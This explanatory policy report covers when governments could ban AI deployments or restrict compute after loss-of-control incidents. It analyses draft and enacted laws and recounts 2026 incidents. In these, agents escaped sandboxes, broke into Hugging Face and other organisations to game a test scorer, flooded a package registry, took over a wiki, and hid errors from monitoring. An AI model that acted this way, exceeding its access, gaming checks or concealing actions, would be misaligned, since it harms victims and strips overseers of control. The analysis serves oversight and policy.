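# Deployment bans and compute controls after AI loss-of-control incidents: criteria, legal powers and arguments

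## What is a loss-of-control incident, and what can a government stop?

Deployment bans and compute controls are two ways a government can restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has acted outside its operators' control. A deployment ban is a legal order that forbids a company to make an AI model available; a suspension is a temporary ban. Compute controls limit the chips, cloud capacity or electricity that developers need to train or run AI systems. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own, with access to other software) took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The agents came from an internal OpenAI research model. A month earlier, a US government order had taken two models from the developer Anthropic offline. That order is a precedent for the legal power,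 but it responded to fears that people would misuse the models, not to a loss of control.

The day after an incident, an official has to decide exactly what to stop. "The model" is too vague, because it could mean the service that customers use, the version that the company's own engineers run, a file that other people have already copied, or a successor still in training, and no single person can shut down all of them.

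### Loss of control and its neighbours

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts against or beyond what its developer or operator intended, and they fail to prevent it or stop it in time. In a hypothetical case, a shipping firm sets an AI agent to cut its computing bill. The agent finds a password in an old log file, opens an account with a second cloud provider and keeps working there after the firm's engineers revoke its access.

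Misuse, ordinary malfunctions and security breaches can look much like loss of control in news reports. If a fraudster rents the same agent and has it write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings, that is misuse, because the system does what a person asks of it. If the agent misreads a decimal point and orders ten times too much fuel, and a clerk cancels the order and switches the agent off, that is an ordinary malfunction. If thieves bribe an engineer and copy the model from the firm's servers, that is a security breach by humans, and the AI system need not have done anything.

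For a ban, the most important distinction is between loss of control and misuse. Misuse involves a person, and blocking that person's account may end it without cutting off other users. A runaway agent may have no such account to block. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions, and it classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability. The difference between the clerk's fuel order and the agent with its own cloud account is therefore one of degree, and depends on whether the operator could stop the system when necessary.

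*The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, defines loss of control differently, as any action that does not accord with human ethical norms. Its three subcategories are misuse, malfunction and misalignment (roughly, a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). This definition may work for testing agents in a laboratory. But a ban based on it would put the fraudster's letters and the runaway agent in the same category, although they need different remedies, and would miss an agent that copies itself to a new server and does nothing unethical there.

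Loss of control can occur without an AI system intending it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial cases, in which a system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as many systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if the disruption is large enough.

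One event can also be two kinds of incident. The July attack was a security breach for Hugging Face and a loss of control for OpenAI. *Deviant Machines* objects to analysing such cases only from the developer's side, because that hides the failures of the code registries and platforms that the agents passed through. The wider view is also useful to officials, because the companies running those registries and platforms can cut an agent off too.

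### How bad is it? Apollo's three degrees

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates such events on two dimensions, severity and persistence. It comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both preventing the system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. A government that switches off a model has done only the first, so a blackout the model had already caused would continue.

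On these two dimensions Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote the report, distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain.
- **Bounded Loss of Control**: great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict Loss of Control**: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

They arrived at the three categories by reading and filtering 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. A work had to contain a scenario, either a detailed story of how events led to an outcome or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. The scenario had to fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and 40 did. It also had to be concrete enough for the team to estimate its economic cost, from existing research or their own rough calculation. Of the 12 that remained,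 eight were Bounded, four were Strict (all of them human extinction), and none was a Deviation.

The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of damage. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion of damage, and Apollo adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the choice of line is open to argument. The choice doesn't affect the result, because the least costly of the 12 scenarios caused $30 billion of damage.

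Stix and colleagues infer from the empty bottom class that "loss of control" does not properly cover small events, nor anything that AI systems had done by the time they wrote. This inference seems hasty, because people who write disaster scenarios have little reason to include small events such as a deleted database. The team also used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, a weakness they acknowledge in part. Their 12 points therefore cannot show a mild but persistent case, which might well be the first kind a government meets. Gruetzemacher describes an example, a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices and are collectively very difficult to eradicate.

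The July attack would count as a Deviation on Apollo's scale, and so not as loss of control, unless its costs passed $1.4 billion. The definition that Gruetzemacher takes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also narrow. It requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A ban that waited for such an event would come too late to do much. The scale is more useful for deciding how strong a response should be. Apollo Research argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations, and that confusing them invites overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for large ones. It also grants that some Deviations may be early warnings.

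### What there is to stop

What a government order can achieve depends on how a model is trained, run and released. Developers train a model by having computers work through enormous numbers of examples and adjust the strength of the connections inside a network until its answers improve. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Most leading companies keep their weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

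Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it (inference). The main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The trained model can then run on a single cluster of a few chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that urges governments to keep the option of restraining AI development. A training run is therefore a large industrial operation at known addresses, while a copy in use may be almost anywhere.

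| What to stop | Who has physical control | Can the authorities undo the stop? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer, or the cloud company whose chips it rents | Yes, the developer can resume from a saved version | The versions saved so far |
| Internal deployment | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company | Yes | The weights |
| Public access | The developer and any cloud company that offers the model | Yes, quickly | The weights and all internal use |
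| A single capability | The developer | Usually, by lifting a filter or restoring a tool | The rest of the model |
| Copies held by others | Whoever holds them | The question rarely arises, because the stop seldom succeeds | An unknown number of further copies |

Most of these stops are easy to undo, which is an argument for using them early. Deletion is the exception, because a company that destroyed every copy of its weights would have to train the model again. But outsiders have no reliable way to check that every copy is gone, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He notes that training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

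Copies held by anyone other than the developer are harder still to control. If a developer has shared the weights with a few partners, the authorities may be able to stop them from spreading, but could hardly prove that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, Barnett rates the release as almost impossible to reverse. An order to the developer can then do little more than stop new downloads from its own site.

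A ban on public deployment stops customers from using a model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers and employees can keep running them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. They trace the regulatory gap to product regulation, where a company develops a product and then sells it, the danger comes from outside use, and legal duties begin at the point of sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already pointed to this possible loophole, which some laws close further than others.

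A company's internal model may also be more dangerous than its public one. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and some internal systems can change the company's code or start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) finds that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A public ban could also make misbehavior harder to detect, because the customers, journalists and independent researchers who notice it in released models would lose access while the company kept using the model. In July 2026 the agents came from an internal model, so there was no public service to withdraw.

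### From a blocked account to a limit on compute

The idea of a graduated response goes back to *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, O'Brien, Ee and Williams borrowed incident-response routines from cybersecurity and listed 20 measures in five groups, from restrictions on single users to full shutdown. They note that much of the list draws on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. They wrote for developers rather than governments and meant the list as a toolbox from which a company could combine several items at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the scheme.

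Blocking accounts is the mildest step, and it works better against misuse than against an agent that nobody is steering. Throttling caps how many requests users can send in a given time, or how many commands the model can pass to other software. The cap on commands is the relevant one for a runaway agent. A developer can also disable a single capability, such as browsing the web, using other programs or setting new sub-goals. Retraining is a less dependable way to disable a capability because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the usual method steers a model away from certain outputs without removing the underlying ability.

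Suspension temporarily takes the whole model away from its users, which harms bystanders much more than lesser measures do. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. Other products are more likely to depend on a model that has been on the market for a year, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. They propose preparing a list of approved customers, including emergency services, who would keep access during a suspension. This works only if the model is still safe when approved customers use it, which is more plausible after misuse than after a loss of control.

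"Shutdown" can mean removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the weights, or forbidding its return until an independent review approves it. An order should specify which of these it requires. For example, cutting power also ends internal use of the model on those machines, but removing it from the market does not.

All of this assumes that the developer still controls access, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models. If a system has spread to other people's machines, the response has to target infrastructure. Gruetzemacher describes three classes of response: measures within a single facility, the shutdown of cloud regions or parts of the network, and the shutdown of power and production. He would reserve the third for threats to humanity's control over its future. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental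 incidents, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which trip and reset quickly. He prefers deliberate steps against an adversarial system, kept in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

The two strongest measures, a halt to training and a general compute limit, fall outside the five groups of 2023. A halt to training prevents a successor but does not affect the current model, which makes sense if the fault lies in how the company trains its models. A general compute limit applies to every developer, including those whose systems were not involved in the incident. In the version that Barnett describes, states forbid training runs above a set amount of compute and gather all larger clusters of AI chips into data centres that they can monitor. Existing models could keep running unless they were catastrophically dangerous, so after most incidents even the model that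 caused the incident could stay in use.

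## What harm have such incidents done so far, and who stopped the systems?

Victims of the 2026 incidents lost data, credentials and working time. The developers usually found out late, sometimes months afterwards. Those who did act in time were often the victims. In all the halts described below, AI companies chose to stop their own systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began during OpenAI's run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of its models' abilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no open route to the internet. According to the company's technical report, they got out on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

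Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the 700 or so attackers were among about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they could pass only by fooling the automatic scorer. The investigators think the agents attacked mainly to find out how that scorer worked.

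The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and collected passwords and digital keys for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They stored material from the attack in an account at another firm and used a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, as a base.

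Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. This considerably limits the known harm, because a corrupted public model could have reached everyone who downloaded it.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face detected and responded to the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

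An internal alert on 19 July then led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already done so. The software developer Simon Willison highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs the sequence from an OpenAI talk. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the first break-in.

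OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server that supplied them with software packages. The company took the server offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and closed the weaknesses it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

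Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. I think regulators can learn the most from the early July stop.

 OpenAI had interrupted the tests, repaired the routes it had found and restarted within about two days, while another way out remained open.

The shutdown after 20 July was much broader, and it took longer than OpenAI first believed. The company blocked ExploitGym and cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of internal models behind the attack and had locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family and shut it down. An official who had ordered this shutdown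 would have depended on OpenAI's inventory of its models, which was wrong from 23 to 29 July.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server, so switching off one model would not have ended the danger. In Apollo Research's terms, the harm had low severity but some persistence.

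Most of these dates rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI set the period METR could examine and was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. Fortune (2026) notes that the review also left out the separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR's account is therefore strong evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but it provides little evidence about how well OpenAI responded.

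### RubyGems, a German wiki and 100 notices

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of packages for the Ruby programming language. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, count more than 2,000 packages submitted on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days and removed over 500 malicious packages. The agents also ran code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, and tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that the theft succeeded, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

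The agents used the packages to fetch public information from British local government websites. OpenAI confirmed the incident and described the tasks as benign. That may well be true, but the agents' methods still forced a registry to turn away new users.

RubyGems stopped the flood of packages without knowing who was behind it, and its later investigation could not determine whether AI agents had made them. Kitts and colleagues identified OpenAI partly because hundreds of package names contained the letters "oai". They published on 11 September, four months after the event. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that they understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry it was responsible. A reporting system that relied on victims would have recorded this as spam. The stop was also incomplete, since agents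 uploaded another 83 packages on 18 June.

From mid-May, OpenAI agents also took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, and used it as a message board. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. Fortune reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down.

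If they are right, OpenAI stopped its agents and kept quiet about it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company later explained that the event was similar to ones it had already shared. The damage to a disused wiki was slight, but OpenAI alone got to decide whether outsiders should know. It has since promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

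By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four Australian government bodies are among them. Agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September.

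The number of notices is a poor measure of damage because it includes cases where models merely used the internet in unintended ways. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data and regards the Hugging Face case as the most severe so far.

### Three breaches that Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review and suspended all cyber evaluations on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by 24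 July and told the victims on 27 July. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches. They might never have learned of them without Anthropic's review.

These breaches were closer to accidents than the Hugging Face attack was. Someone had misconfigured the test environments, and the models proceeded as if the targets were simulated. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The configuration error therefore explains how the models got out, but not everything they did afterwards.

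Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 that could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Developers run so many tests that even a failure this rare will recur. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

| Incident | Harm | Who noticed | When the public learned of the developer's role | What ended or contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
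| RubyGems, May–June | Over 2,000 unwanted packages, four days without new sign-ups | RubyGems, by 12 May | 11 September, from outside researchers | RubyGems closed sign-ups, though some uploads followed later |
| German wiki, from mid-May | About 17,000 posts | The wiki's moderators, by June | 4 September, from outside researchers | Probably OpenAI |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Stolen credentials, data and private code | Hugging Face the same week, OpenAI on 19–20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face responded |
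| Three organisations, April–July | Unauthorised access to production systems | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | Limited internet access | OpenAI | September, from OpenAI | OpenAI contained it and paused training |

### What the companies halted

After the July shutdown, OpenAI restricted its training more widely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

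In another pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed work on 1 October.

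This was a better basis for restarting than the repairs of early July, because OpenAI looked for routes it did not yet know about. But the company set its own condition for restarting and judged for itself that the condition had been met. It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

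OpenAI also cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The decision kept the model from customers before it had harmed any of them, but did not by itself end internal use.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls this a temporary halt in AI training, which could be misread as a halt to all training. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so Anthropic's more specific description is the better guide. The entry also lists stronger security protocols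 and organisational changes among the consequences.

These measures affected training, tests, internal use and one unreleased model. The main loss was the companies' own research time, so the pauses of 2026 offer little evidence about what would happen if a model already in public use were banned.

### Were the halts really voluntary?

The companies made these decisions themselves, but often under outside pressure. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim went public. It acknowledged the wiki and RubyGems incidents only when outside researchers published them. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which gave them reason to reassure investors and to avoid bad news.

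Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence on the other side. The company published within a week of finding the incidents, though it could probably have stayed silent for longer, because two of the victims had noticed nothing. But it started looking only after a competitor's disclosure, about three months after its own earliest breach.

The companies could stop their systems within days once they recognised a serious problem. But no government ordered these halts, as one did with the June order against Anthropic, so the halts do not show whether a company would comply with an order it opposed.

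### Did the trouble start in the laboratory?

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches began in evaluations. OpenAI attributes the RubyGems incident to what appears to have been a training run, and the September event involved a research model. A rule that applied only to public products would not have covered any of them.

This finding may be incomplete because the companies looked for incidents in their training and evaluation records, which may never show misconduct in a customer's own systems. METR has separately documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents can act against a user's intentions in ordinary use as well as in a laboratory.

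The other reason is that a laboratory system and a public product can be versions of the same model. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, and a version with reduced safeguards took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, the public version is safer, and a ban on it would have removed the better-protected version. But its safety depends on the safeguards continuing to work, because the underlying model is capable of joining such an attack.

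### How far was this from a catastrophe?

Legislators have set their thresholds for catastrophic harm far above anything described here. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. SB 53, which became law in California in 2025, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. These thresholds don't settle whether the events of 2026 meet other legal definitions.

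The victims and developers describe the harm in terms of servers, credentials and lost time, so any dollar comparison is rough. If cleaning up after the Hugging Face attack took 100 specialists 90 days at $2,000 each per day, it would cost $18 million, less than 4% of the lower California figure. Stolen code and data would add to that, but they would have to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the total to reach that figure.

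The agents' access was more serious than the damage they did with it. They had production credentials and administrator rights at a company that distributes AI models to many others, and they used this access mainly to improve their results on a test. Agents with the same access but a different goal could have deleted data or altered code that other companies rely on. A government whose threshold counted only completed damage, and not this kind of access, would have had no grounds to act in July.

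## Which events should trigger a ban or a compute restriction?

A trigger is an event or finding that permits or requires an intervention under a law or proposal. Lawmakers use four kinds of trigger: past harm, conduct such as resisting a shutdown, a dangerous capability shown in tests, and the size of the model or its developer. Many laws combine them, for example by requiring a report when a model above a certain size causes a death.

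Two bills before the US Congress, two state laws and the EU AI Act contain the main definitions. Only the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, would let a government switch off a model because an incident fits its definition. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have government testers estimate how likely a model is to cause the incidents the bill defines. In California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, the definitions determine what developers have to report.

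A definition that suits incident reporting may be far too broad for a ban, because an unnecessary ban cuts off every customer, while an unnecessary report means some paperwork for the developer.

### Harm done

Under the Kill Switch Act, one kind of "covered incident" is conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In California a single injury is enough for two kinds of incident, but the threshold for property damage is ten times as high. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in the AGORA database, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

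- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

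Every category except deception requires actual harm. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

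The amended RAISE Act repeats the four categories almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for a "serious" incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment".

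Harm triggers depend on deaths and losses, which leave evidence that people other than the developer can collect, and few people would object to a government acting after ten deaths. But these triggers would probably not have covered the access that the agents gained in July, since the rough clean-up estimate of $18 million is less than a fifth of the Kill Switch Act's threshold. LawAI points out that even a foreign state's theft of model weights will often fall outside SB 53, because nobody has been hurt yet.

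A developer can also dispute how losses are counted. Suppose an agent does $20 million of damage at each of 60 companies, or $1.2 billion in total. If each break-in counts as a separate incident, each falls far below California's $1 billion threshold. The Kill Switch Act has no "single incident" wording, so officials could more easily add the losses together, but they would still have to show that the system caused those losses.

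### Conduct

The Kill Switch Act has three more kinds of covered incident, and none of them requires any harm:

- "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system;
- "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator".

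The bill lists four examples of a loss-of-control scenario. The system may disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights. Access to the weights is especially serious because a system that can copy them elsewhere may keep running after its developer shuts down the original.

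Conduct triggers let officials act before harm occurs, but they can also cover trivial events. Suppose a coding agent fails a test, deletes the log line that records the failure and reports success. It has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, and the Kill Switch Act sets no minimum for how serious the concealment must be. Agents already behave in similar ways. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* mentions six reports that OpenAI published in September, which included agents covering up their mistakes. The Act requires any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and a proportionate response to the deleted log line might be no order.

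The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is broader still. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers loss-of-control scenarios, "scheming behavior" (deceiving designers or operators), threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary will weaponise a system, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It also covers attempts. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario through seven alternatives, including a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" and one that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Only one alternative, harmful unpredictability, mentions harm, so a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English meets the definition. The definition could work as a list of things for testers to measure, but as a ground for a ban it would cover almost every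 chatbot on the market.

New York considered a narrower design. An early version of the RAISE bill on the New York State Senate website covered incidents in which a frontier model was "autonomously engaging in behavior" of a certain kind, but only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This condition would have excluded the deleted log line but would not have required a death. The amended law has no such category.

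Both federal bills depend partly on what the developer or operator intended, which could help companies avoid them. A company could give its agents very broad instructions, such as to use any available method, and then argue that it intended whatever they did. That argument would be risky after a break-in, because it comes close to admitting a deliberate crime, but it might work for milder conduct. A company could more easily avoid the bills by monitoring less, because it would then find fewer incidents. LawAI therefore recommends that California combine a wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

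The word "goal" in the Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control also causes problems. An agent that switches off an alarm to finish a repair is pursuing the goal its operator gave it, but by forbidden means. The bill's examples suggest that the drafters wanted to cover such an agent, but the main clause does not clearly do so. The definition may also cover misuse. A user who tricks a model into attacking a bank gives it a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and "operator" probably does not include that user, because the bill mentions operators and users separately elsewhere. Read literally, the definition would then apply to the attack. Congress could avoid this by excluding goals that a user supplies.

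### Capability shown in tests

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, even if the model has not done it. None of the five texts automatically bans a model because of a test result. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest, because a developer could not release an advanced model without taking part in the government's testing programme, but a bad result would not by itself block the release. Under SB 53, large developers set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The June order against Anthropic was also based on what people might do with two models, not on anything the models had done outside their operators' control.

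This kind of trigger can work before release, when a restriction disrupts the fewest people. But it can miss modest agents that are dangerous only in large numbers, and it takes little account of the developer's precautions. Anthropic's three breaches, for instance, began with badly configured test environments. The trigger can also restrict useful models, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for a company that wants to fix them.

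Developers can avoid a capability trigger by testing less thoroughly. LawAI describes this weakness in SB 53, under which large developers send the state summaries of whatever assessments of internal use they choose to conduct. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of frontier models partly prevents this by calling for results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out its full abilities. Government testers would have less reason than a developer to test a model lightly, but the model could still deliberately perform badly, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats as scheming.

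### Size

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill set a threshold of 10^26 calculations of training compute. The Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A training-compute threshold is useful for deciding who has to obey a law, because a company can calculate its compute in advance and small firms can be sure they are exempt. Exceeding the threshold is a poor reason for a ban, since a large model may never have misbehaved. The threshold can also exclude a model that has caused an incident. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack passed 10^26 operations. It expects more efficient training to produce models below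 the threshold that are more capable than today's best, and recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, whatever their size.

A developer might try to stay just under a compute threshold by training a smaller model and improving it later, so SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, which weakens it as computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices halve, a developer can do twice as many calculations before the law applies.

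The revenue test may leave a larger gap. If "such technology" means a single model, a model that went on sale in March would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so it might not trigger the Act until the following January. The Department of Homeland Security could probably close this gap, because the bill directs it to update the definitions by rule.

### Does the testing exception survive an escape?

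The Kill Switch Act covers incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exception is sensible because developers have to provoke bad behaviour to find it, and they would test less if finding it could lead to a shutdown order. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test, and Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, concluded in July that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the proposed law.

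The bill's definitions give some support to the opposite view. They require red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment", simulate real-world conditions and use adversarial methods to find flaws. By 11 July the agents were on Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI did not control and which were not a simulation, so what they did from then on is hard to call red-teaming.

That leaves "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing with the three features above, so other structured testing must lack at least one of them, or the phrase would be redundant. The missing feature could be the controlled environment. OpenAI could then argue that a structured test, with set tasks and an automatic scorer, was still running while its agents were inside Hugging Face.

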